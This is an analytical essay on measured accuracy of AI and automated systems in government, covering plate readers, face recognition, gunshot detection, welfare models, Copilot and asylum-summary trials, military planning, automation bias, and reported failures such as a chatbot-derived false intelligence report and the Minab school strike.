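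A better camera would not have prevented the 161 errors, because cars stay on California's statewide list until the agency that entered them removes them. Entries by the county sheriff never expire automatically, while Los Angeles police entries on the department's own list expire after three days. Langley similarly complains that the FBI's national database of stolen cars is a static file in which one police force cannot correct another's entry. Flock lets a force suppress alerts for a plate it has cleared, but the next town's police will still receive them. Langley is shifting blame away from his product, but the Los Angeles evidence supports his complaint.

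### From a wrong alert to a wrongful stop

The Drive's interviewer, Joel Feder, had himself been stopped after a mistaken plate match. Police in Plymouth, Minnesota, surrounded him and his wife in a car park while he was reviewing a Range Rover. An officer in California had entered an incomplete plate number in the FBI's database, and Flock's software matched it to a plate that also contained a small "10". The Plymouth officers had a photograph showing the "10" but did not act on the difference. The error could have been caught at data entry, in the software's matching, or by the Plymouth officers before the stop.

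The Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over licence-plate readers, found 27 cases since 2018 in which the cameras contributed to police stopping or jailing innocent people. It has added more cases since July. In nearly two-thirds of the 27, officers pointed guns before they realised the mistake. In Sherwood, Arkansas, in February 2026, they held a couple at gunpoint over one misread digit, with a six-week-old baby in the back seat. Machine errors account for about a third of the cases. In the others, officers entered wrong information or misinterpreted what the system showed them.

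The institute drew its list from news reports and court records, and thinks it is an undercount. Oak Park, Illinois, is the only place it knows of that regularly published such errors. In a typical reporting period, officers there stopped drivers after Flock alerts and then released a third or more of them because the data were wrong. Oak Park ended its contract in August 2025.

Official audits of plate readers often don't measure how accurately the cameras read plates. The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader* found that police in the Texas city had generally reported accurate figures during a trial of Flock's cameras, apart from some missing or late data. This finding is about the department's reporting and doesn't show that the cameras were accurate.

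### Live face recognition in London

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, runs live face recognition from vans in busy streets. Software from the Japanese company NEC scores how closely each passing face matches the photographs on a watchlist, and alerts officers when a score passes a set threshold. The force claims that the system is accurate and, at the threshold it uses, treats ethnic groups alike.

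Early results were poor. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the force's trials for a report published in 2019. Of 42 matches, officers confirmed only eight as correct. They stopped 14 people who turned out to be someone else. For the remaining matches, they lost the person in the crowd or did not find the match credible enough to act on.

The newer figures are far better. In its annual report of September 2025, the force counted ten false alerts in a year, out of just over 2,000 alerts and more than three million faces scanned. About one alert in 200 was wrong, compared with seven in ten for Roseville's plate readers. Officers normally establish on the spot whether an alert is correct by speaking to the person and checking their identity, so this is a decent field measurement even though the force assessed its own system. A precision of over 99% is impressive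 because wanted people are rare in a crowd.

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, independently tested NEC's facial recognition software in 2023. Around 400 volunteers, some of whom the laboratory knew to be on the watchlist, walked past the cameras among ordinary crowds. At the threshold recommended at the time, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. With 10,000 photographs on the list, it wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000.

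Ten errors in three million faces is an error rate about fifty times lower than that. The force has since used a stricter threshold, which probably makes the system miss more people on the watchlist. The number of additional misses is unknown because the yearly count doesn't include a miss rate. The force could measure the miss rate by putting some of its own staff on the watchlist.

At the recommended threshold, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups. At lower thresholds, the software wrongly flagged Black people more often than others. In live use, eight of the ten people the system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. The force replied that ten cases are too few to show a bias. But even if 40% of the passers-by had been Black, eight or more of ten independent false alerts would fall on Black people by chance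 only about 1% of the time.

The disparity could come from the watchlist rather than the software. If a watchlist contains many photographs of young Black men, a young Black man who walks past is more likely to resemble one of them. Either cause would make him more likely to be wrongly flagged. The risk to any one passer-by is very low, but the force scans millions of faces, so the disparity is worth investigating.

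London's result applies to one piece of software at one setting and can't be assumed to hold for other police face recognition systems. In December 2025 the Home Office, the interior ministry, published the laboratory's tests of a different product, which police used to search the national database of custody photographs. At a low threshold, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that showed no significant bias in independent tests. These searches help detectives investigate after a crime and do not involve officers in the street, so the figures are not evidence against the vans.

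### Gunshot detection in New York

ShotSpotter uses a network of rooftop microphones to locate loud bangs, and alerts police when its software and human reviewers judge a bang to be gunfire. Its vendor, SoundThinking, has claimed 97% accuracy. New York City Comptroller Brad Lander audited the city's use of ShotSpotter in June 2024 and found that officers confirmed a shooting after only 8% to 20% of alerts in the months he sampled.

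Both figures can come from almost the same data. In June 2023, New York police answered 940 alerts:

| What officers found | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded | 47 | 5% |
| No proof either way | 771 | 82% |

The precision was 13% if every unproven alert was false, and 95%, close to the vendor's figure, if every one was real gunfire. SoundThinking counts an alert as correct unless the police report a mistake, and police can rarely prove one. Its method therefore counts 771 unproven alerts a month as correct.

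The police department and the company objected that a lack of evidence does not mean there was no shooting. People pick up cartridge cases or drive away, and a bullet that hits nobody may leave no witness. The 13% figure is therefore not necessarily the system's accuracy. The objection is weaker as a defence of the purchase, because the city pays for the system to help officers find victims, evidence or suspects, and they could not confirm a shooting after 87% of the alerts. Lander also reported that officers spent about 427 hours that month on alerts they did not confirm.

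The audit could not determine the system's precision, meaning the share of alerts that were real gunfire, and more visits by patrol cars would not resolve this. Comparing the alerts with footage from nearby street cameras would narrow the range. Firing blanks at known times and places would measure how many shots the microphones fail to detect, but not how many fireworks the system misclassifies as shots.

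The two largest customers drew opposite conclusions from similar figures. Chicago's inspector general found that 9% of some 50,000 alerts in 2020 and 2021 led to evidence of a gun crime, and the city switched the system off in September 2024. New York's police renewed their contract that December.

### Weapons scanners

Evolv Technology sells walk-through scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. It advertised that the scanners used AI to detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings, so people could walk through without taking off their bags. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of making deceptive claims about what the scanners could detect and their accuracy compared with metal detectors.

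The complaint described a school where a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Staff raised the sensitivity afterwards, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing, but it had to stop making unsupported claims and let certain schools cancel their contracts. The company said the case concerned its past marketing and did not challenge the scanners' fundamental effectiveness. That is accurate in a narrow sense, because the FTC compared the advertising with the company's evidence and did not run its own trial. The case therefore does not establish what share of knives a school's scanner will miss.

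In 2024, New York's police published results from a small, month-long trial of the weapons scanners at 20 subway stations. In 2,749 scans, the machines found 12 knives and no guns, and gave 118 false alarms. Only about 9% of the alarms were correct, although some 96% of the scans produced no false alarm. Officers could check each alarm by searching the bag, but they did not search people who set off no alarm. The pilot therefore could not measure the share of weapons the scanners missed, which is the most important figure for a weapons scanner.

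### Benefits and fraud models

Amsterdam made an unusually careful attempt to build a fair model, Smart Check, for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The city hoped it would be more accurate and less biased than caseworkers. The developers trained it on past investigations, left out details such as nationality, and consulted outside experts and a council of benefit recipients. The recipients opposed the model. When an early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch nationals, the developers reweighted groups in the training data until the difference had almost gone.

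The city then tried Smart Check on some 1,600 real applications over three months in 2023. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the model was no better than caseworkers at picking applications that warranted investigation. It also flagged more people, although the city had wanted fewer investigations. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

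The city was both the developer and the customer. It had set its requirements beforehand and abandoned the project when the model did not meet them in the pilot. The pilot was short and had few cases in each group, so it does not rule out that such a model could work. It also provided little information about applications that nobody flagged.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a similar model on a much larger scale to select housing benefit claims for review. In a pilot, about 64% of the claims it selected were being paid at the wrong rate. The Guardian reported in June 2024, from figures obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, that the share after the pilot was only about a third, and that the department had reviewed correct claims from some 200,000 people over three years.

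A hit rate of one-third may still be useful if random checks would find far fewer errors, and a review is not an accusation of fraud. Whether the reviews are worth the trouble to the other two-thirds depends on how much they recover and how difficult they are for claimants. The gap between the pilot and the later results shows the risk of basing a budget on a pilot. Without a published account of how the cases differed, it is unclear whether the model got worse or the pilot cases were easier.

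A second model at the department looks for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. An internal analysis, released in late 2024 after a freedom of information request, found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department replied that a member of staff always makes the final decision and that its use of the model remained reasonable and proportionate. The published version withheld the details, including which groups the model selected too often, so outsiders cannot work out how large the disparities are.

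| System and period | Claim | Measured result | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock cameras, Roseville, 2023–24 | 93% of plates read correctly | 71% of 1,427 alerts were misreads | Miss rate; results in typical cities |
| Axon in-car cameras, Los Angeles, 2025 | None audited | 161 correct readings of cars that were not stolen | Misread rate; share of alerts that were wrong |
| Live face recognition, London, 2024–25 | Accurate and fair at the set threshold | 10 false alerts in about 2,000 | Miss rate; why 8 of the 10 people were Black |
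| ShotSpotter, New York, June 2023 | 97% accuracy | 13% of 940 alerts confirmed | Whether the 82% without proof were gunfire |
| Evolv scanners, New York subway, 2024 | Detects weapons, ignores harmless items | 12 knives and 118 false alarms | Miss rate |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam, 2023 | Better and fairer than caseworkers | No better, and newly biased | Errors in unflagged applications |
| Housing benefit model, UK, three years to 2023 | 64% of flagged claims wrong in a pilot | About a third wrong | Why the rate fell |

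## Trials with officials and experiments on human review

Government offices have not used general language models long enough to build up an audit record like the one for plate readers. Most of the evidence comes from trials in which staff used a model for a few months. The organisers usually asked staff how much time they thought they had saved, and only occasionally checked whether the work was correct.

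### Office assistants in the British civil service

From October to December 2024, 20,000 British officials had access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language-model assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% did not want to go back to working without it.

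The 26-minute figure comes from a survey near the end of the trial. Participants chose a range for the time they saved each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged the results. Just over a third of the licence holders answered, and people who liked the tool may have been more likely to reply. The trial had no comparison group, and nobody graded the participants' work.

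The Department for Business and Trade, which took part in the same trial, evaluated its own 1,000 licences more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). About 300 participants returned a week-long diary in which they noted how long each task took with Copilot and guessed how long it would have taken without. If someone had thrown away Copilot's output, or had done the task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time as a loss. This cut the average saving on a data-analysis task from 2 hours to 0.6, but the saving on drafting a document fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3. Generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour.

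The evaluators also watched six people work with Copilot and five without it, and scored the results out of five:

| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 4 | 2.5 | 13 | 42 |
| Writing emails | 4.3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Data analysis in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25 | 21 |
| PowerPoint slides | 1.5 | 5 | 11 | 19 |

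The department acknowledged that eleven people are far too few to settle anything, but the Excel result is a reason to be cautious about the diaries. Diary keepers believed that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, while the people evaluators observed were slower with it and made more mistakes.

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), a separate experiment with a control group, found a similar split. Human markers scored answers to a task about documents and a task about data. On the document task, staff who used AI scored 17% higher than the control group and took 34% less time. On the data task, they scored 12% lower and were no faster. Models have improved a great deal at data analysis since then, so that gap may well have disappeared.

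The business department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive, though it had collected little data on this. Some participants said they had used the time for more strategic work, while others attended training or took a lunchtime walk.

The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) used a survey to compare 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 colleagues who did not have it, adjusting for their jobs, backgrounds and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. Users also rated the quality of their work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. Licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, so the adjustment may not have removed all the bias. The quality scores are also people's opinions of their own work. The trial was limited to central-office staff, so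 it provides no evidence about how the tool would affect decisions on benefit claims.

Programmers reported larger savings in a British trial of AI coding assistants with more than 1,000 technical staff, described in *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (Markson, 2025). IDM's *Treasury Copilot Trial Reveals Mixed Results* reported that only about a quarter of participants were using Copilot frequently by the end of a 14-week trial with 218 staff at the Australian Treasury.

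I expect these assistants to save office staff some time, but probably less than the staff think. None of the trials can show how often the output was wrong.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, which decides asylum claims in Britain, tested AI on work where mistakes matter much more. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools. One uses a language model to summarise interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, and the other finds and summarises the department's information about applicants' home countries.

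The summary tool had two eight-week trials in 2024, the first with 60 caseworkers using it and the second with 45. Each trial also had a comparison group of 15. Caseworkers with the tool took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review a transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The search tool saved 37 minutes a case in a trial with 50 users and 30 non-users. Caseworkers logged these times themselves, and the department chose the offices because they were available.

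Quality assessors checked a sample of decisions from both groups and judged a similar proportion of each to be sound. These checks are better evidence than asking caseworkers how they felt, but the department did not publish the sample size, and a small sample would reveal only a large difference.

However, technical specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The trial therefore measured only decisions made with summaries that a specialist had approved. The 23-minute saving also excludes the specialists' time, which could cancel much of it if each check took 15 minutes.

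The tool went into operation on 27 April 2026. The next day, the minister listed the safeguards in a written answer to Parliament, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026). Caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, assessors regularly check interviews and decisions, and the department was setting up a way for staff to report errors. He did not mention specialists checking each summary before it reaches a caseworker. If 9% of summaries were still faulty and nobody removed them, caseworkers would receive 90 faulty summaries in every thousand. The department may have improved the tool since the trial, but the minister gave no newer figure.

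Requiring caseworkers to read everything is a good rule, but it conflicts with the tool's purpose of saving time. A summary can save time without breaking this rule by reminding caseworkers of a case they last saw weeks ago, as several of them described. It can also save time because caseworkers skim the transcript, and the trial could not distinguish the two. None of the caseworkers interviewed felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, but this is weak reassurance because people are often unaware of such influence.

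In a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration-law information service, lawyers also argue that both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" instead of merely organising the evidence. They think this could let applicants challenge refusals.

### An older test with blind marking

Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, commissioned a better-designed test of summaries in early 2024. Amazon ran it using Meta's Llama2-70B, the most promising of the models it tried. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* says the model had to summarise five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, picking out recommendations and mentions of ASIC, with page references. Assessors scored the AI and human summaries without knowing which were which. The AI summaries scored 47% and the human ones 81%, according to Futurism.

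Llama2-70B is several generations old, so this result is almost no evidence of how today's models perform. Information Age reported that the regulator expected future models to do better. Blind marking against human work is still the right method, and the same test with a current model would cost little to run.

### Battle plans in the US Air Force

The US Air Force has compared AI with people at drawing up *courses of action*, such as a plan for striking a set of targets with the aircraft available. In the second of its 2025 experiments, military staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude said the mistakes were subtle ones, such as not considering which sensors suit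 the weather.

In its official account of the same experiment, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the U.S. Air Force called the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Both accounts can be true if the human plans often failed too. The Air Force added that, in one case, a single correction to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

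The AI clearly outperformed people in the third experiment. In September 2025, companies and an in-house team brought their tools to Las Vegas to work on planning problems alongside American, Canadian and British personnel. Henley reports in the official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans. The tools took less than a minute, while the people took about 19 minutes. The organisers saw no hallucinations.

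This is one of the strongest published results in favour of AI in military work, though the officer in charge, Colonel John Ohlund, openly acknowledged its limits. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that he deliberately gave the participants unfamiliar problems under time pressure. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare. The AI's one-minute time also excludes the work done by people at the company behind the winning tool, who had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

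The 97% is also the best tool's score, and the Air Force did not publish the others. Using the best score is fair if the same tool would do best on new problems, since a buyer would choose the best tool too. The simulation did not fully include weather, so people introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand, and it is unclear how well the experiment tested for the kind of mistake General Claude described. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

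The Air Force continued the experiments in 2026 but has published less about accuracy. After a trial in May, Ohlund reported faster decisions before the data analysis was finished (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) describes a later two-week experiment in similar terms and gives no error rate for the tools or the people.

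Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser, told a conference in November that AI had "really earned its place" in recognising targets. But he said vendors had continually overpromised on automated intelligence analysis, which "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). He gave no figures for either judgement.

No published trial seems to measure how accurately officials work with the leading models of late 2026. Older trials probably understate what those models can do, but they are a better guide to how staff behave around a machine that is usually right, because people have changed much less than the models.

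### How people respond to a machine's mistakes

When agencies admit that a model makes errors, they usually add that a person checks the output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts, weakens this safeguard. It can lead reviewers to act on a wrong suggestion or to stop looking for things the machine did not mention. Even conscientious reviewers can do this, because if the machine is right 98 times out of 100, skipping the check will rarely let an error through.

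Some of the clearest measurements come from doctors. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for the inexperienced radiologists and 45% for the very experienced ones.

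In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), 18 clinicians, most of whom had suggestions from software, labelled medical terms in patients' notes. For one group, the researchers added 21 suggestions that marked the wrong passages. The clinicians tended to correct the software's errors but took less initiative in finding terms it had missed. The groups had only three to five people each, so the result is tentative. If it holds for casework, an asylum officer would be more likely to correct a wrong date in a summary than to notice that it had left out an arrest.

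Chatbots have similar effects on people outside medicine. Researchers at the Wharton business school gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and access to a chatbot whose answers they had secretly made right or wrong. Participants' accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone when the chatbot was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. The researchers call this uncritical reliance "cognitive surrender", according to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, which also found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI affects its own users.

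Based on the Wharton figures, users of such a chatbot gain more than they lose if it is right more than roughly 38% of the time. Current models easily exceed that rate on most questions. So although automation bias is a poor argument against using AI at all, it is a very good reason not to assume that the person will catch the AI's mistakes.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, tested whether people in the Netherlands followed a recommendation more readily when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. They found no evidence of this in three studies, the last with 1,345 civil servants. The results are evidence against the idea that officials are especially deferential to computers, but they do not show that officials check the advice. A person who defers equally to a colleague and a machine will still pass on the machine's mistakes.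 The civil servants may also have been unusually wary, because they took part soon after a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits in which an algorithm had treated families unfairly.

In a national security experiment, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. The participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for mistakes, so the effect may be larger or smaller among trained analysts. Still, the pattern suggests that a one-hour introduction to chatbots may not be enough to protect agency staff from automation bias.

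Benefits caseworkers have also taken part in a randomised trial of chatbot help. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) summarises the trial as finding that chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. An office therefore has to know how accurate a chatbot is before it can count on this help.

### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose an office uses AI to summarise 10,000 documents, and 200 of the summaries (2%) contain an error. If reviewers catch 70% of these errors, they fix 140 and miss 60, so the error rate falls to 0.6%.

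Reviewers can also introduce errors, which most accounts of human review leave out. If they wrongly change 1% of the 9,800 good summaries, they add 98 new errors, and the office ends up with 158.

Now suppose a better model halves the errors to 100. If reviewers still catch 70%, only 30 get through. But if reviewers have come to trust the model and catch only 40%, 60 get through, the same number as with the old model.

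A 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gives good reason to expect some decline of this kind. Volunteers searched cluttered images for a particular kind of object, much as airport staff search for weapons. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything get used to answering "no" and give up searching sooner. Reading a summary is a different task, so these percentages don't carry over, but the same habit could easily form.

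Errors are harder to notice in fluent writing than in garbled writing. Participants in an Australian government trial of Copilot encountered what the Digital Transformation Agency calls "believable but ill-informed statements", which a reviewer has to check against the source to catch. A police officer can check a plate alert by looking at the car, but someone checking an asylum summary properly has to read the transcript, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. One participant in the Australian trial complained that double-checking significantly reduced any time saved.

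In the British business department, 22% of the people who returned diaries had noticed Copilot presenting false information as fact, and 43% had not. Those who had not may have used it for safer tasks, such as polishing the tone of an email, and some may have believed false statements they read. Several users told interviewers they did not check thoroughly when nobody else would see the output.

The 70% catch rate is an assumption, and agencies do not seem to publish their own rates. An office could measure its rate by slipping summaries with known errors into reviewers' normal work. Until somebody does that, the effect of human review is unknown.

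### When there are too few reviewers

Checking all 10,000 summaries at five minutes each would take about 830 hours, or six hours for every error caught. If the model improved until only 0.2% of summaries were wrong, the same checking would catch 14 errors and take about 60 hours for each. A manager short of staff will find that much time hard to justify, even if some of those errors would ruin somebody's life.

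AI tools for military planning can produce options far faster than people can review them. In the Air Force's second experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per option, a person would need more than 100 hours to check one tool's output. In practice, commanders would read only a few of the options, which is safe only if the tool ranks them well.

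In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back.

Rojas was speaking about the department's technology at a conference, and did not propose leaving decisions about food benefits to a machine. He said AI agents should have minimal privileges, and should run without a person only where the agency has a good risk-management framework and continuously monitors its networks and tools. These conditions are sensible limits on the damage a faulty agent could do, but they would not reveal that a summary was false, because a false summary travels over a network in the same way as a true one. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US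 Customs and Border Protection, spoke at the same event in favour of keeping people involved.

Reviewers can check AI output without reading all of it. The table applies some ways of doing this to the same 10,000 summaries and 200 errors, still assuming that reviewers catch 70% of the errors they come across. It also assumes that a risk score puts 60% of the errors in the riskiest fifth of the summaries, and that an automatic checker flags 80% of the bad summaries and 10% of the good ones.

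| Method | Summaries people read | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 10,000 | 140 | 60 |
| Read a random fifth | 2,000 | 28 | 172 |
| Read the riskiest fifth | 2,000 | 84 | 116 |
| Read what an automatic checker flags | 1,140 | 112 | 88 |

Random sampling is a good way to estimate how common errors are, but it catches few of them. America's food benefit, SNAP, has used it for decades. States recheck a random sample of cases every month, which is how officials know that over- and underpayments amounted to about 11% of SNAP spending in the 2024 financial year. SNAP also shows that an agency can measure a serious problem for years without solving it.

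Targeting works better if the score can separate risky cases from safe ones. The clinicians' experiment gives an idea of how well that might work. The software marked about a third of its labels as low-confidence, and 30% of those were wrong, compared with 10% of the others. Checking only the low-confidence third would have saved much of the effort and covered about 60% of the wrong labels. The other 40% would have gone through unread, and the lack of a low-confidence mark would have suggested they were safe. Many of the AI agents that the Princeton group tested were worse at identifying their own errors.

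*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) uses simulation to examine whether AI could make it cheaper to reduce errors in SNAP. Simulation is a reasonable way to compare designs before involving real claimants, but it cannot establish how many errors a tired caseworker will notice in the cases the software selects. Results can also change greatly between testing and use. The British housing benefit model had a much lower hit rate in use than in its pilot.

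The evidence for automatic checking comes partly from the Princeton group's tests, where a language model found the agents' payment errors by auditing their records. Primer's own figures for its checker are weaker evidence. The checker may miss the errors that the first model tends to make, because two language models may have the same weaknesses. If it flagged only half of the bad summaries instead of 80%, reviewers would catch 70 errors instead of the 112 in the table.

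Ordinary software can check a quotation or a date in a summary against the transcript without this blind spot, but only if the summary cites its sources. The Home Office left these references out of its asylum summaries during the trial to keep the tool simple, and caseworkers complained that they could not tell where in the transcript to look.

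## Reported failures in military and civilian use

Most of the failures that people cite in arguments about AI in government became public because somebody talked to a journalist or looked up a suspicious reference, and never appeared in an audit or a trial. The best known is the near-interception of a Chinese ship, which is the main evidence in Gebru and Bender's article.

### The Chinese ship

CNN published the story on 18 September 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells CNN's account of what happened:

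1. A special operations analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific, which has its headquarters in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted messages, from government databases. It wrongly concluded that the cargo included nuclear weapons components.
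3. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called the operation off.

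CNN relied on four anonymous sources. In a passage quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said that aircraft were in the air. Ynet attributes both details to all four sources, which makes the account look better supported than it is.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot judge how bad the chatbot's mistake was. Officials presumably know more than they have disclosed, since one source called the report "entirely false". Many industrial goods, such as vacuum pumps and carbon fibre, have both civilian and nuclear uses, so the chatbot may have mistaken a listed item for a weapons part, as a human analyst could have done. It may instead have hallucinated an item that was not on the manifest.

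It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or one built for the government. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones, so the distinction may matter little for judging the model's quality. It matters more for deciding what to fix. An analyst who pasted secrets into a public chatbot would have broken security rules, and the military could respond by enforcing them. If the analyst used an approved tool in the approved way, many colleagues could make the same mistake.

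The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific gave CNN no comment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either. No official appears to have confirmed or denied the story since. Many outlets repeated it within a day, but they were retelling CNN's report, so their coverage is not independent confirmation.

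The outline is at least plausible, because US forces were already boarding ships in the region that spring. The cover of the DoD Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), a report to Congress on the war, shows marines boarding an Iranian-flagged tanker on 20 May.

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, soon demanded an investigation. They asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access so they could examine the ship incident, a strike on an Iranian school, and any other significant undisclosed AI targeting failures. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and may see classified material, but their letter cites only "a public report" and describes the error as a "potential AI-hallucination". IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026)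 points out that the senators released nothing that independently establishes either failure.

American intelligence made a similar mistake long before chatbots existed. In 1993 the United States alleged that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US warships shadowed it until inspectors searched the cargo at a Saudi port and found none. A false report about a Chinese cargo therefore does not by itself show that AI has made intelligence less reliable. Showing that would require comparing how often analysts make mistakes with and without a chatbot.

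### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. Published death tolls range from more than 150 to more than 170, and most of the dead were children. According to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026), it was the deadliest reported strike of the war. The building had once been part of a military base, and the intelligence behind the strike did not show that it had become a school.

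The best-documented failure is outdated data, which could have happened without any AI. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old.

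The military was also using AI to choose targets. Its Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many feeds and can suggest and rank targets. Anthropic's Claude was built into it, and the combined system reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a preliminary assessment by Central Command that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they blamed on "human error in wartime".

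For *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) spoke to former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the compound was probably on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI could even have prevented the strike. An internet search would have turned up the school, and software that compares satellite images could have spotted its new walls and separate entrance.

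That may well be true, but it only helps if somebody runs the comparison. Much of Albergotti's account also describes how the military normally selects targets, with less detail about what happened to this one.

It is just as uncertain whether anyone made a final check. Commanders can order *target vetting*, an optional step in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven programme, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Lawmakers asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the target, and Military Times reported in March that they were still waiting for an answer.

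| Stage | Reported failure | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the change | A note from 2019 never reached the target database | Why later reviews did not correct the entry |
| Selecting the target | The school was on a list of military targets | Whether Maven or human analysts put it there |
| Checking the target | The imagery was seven years old, and nobody removed the school from the list | Whether commanders ordered vetting |

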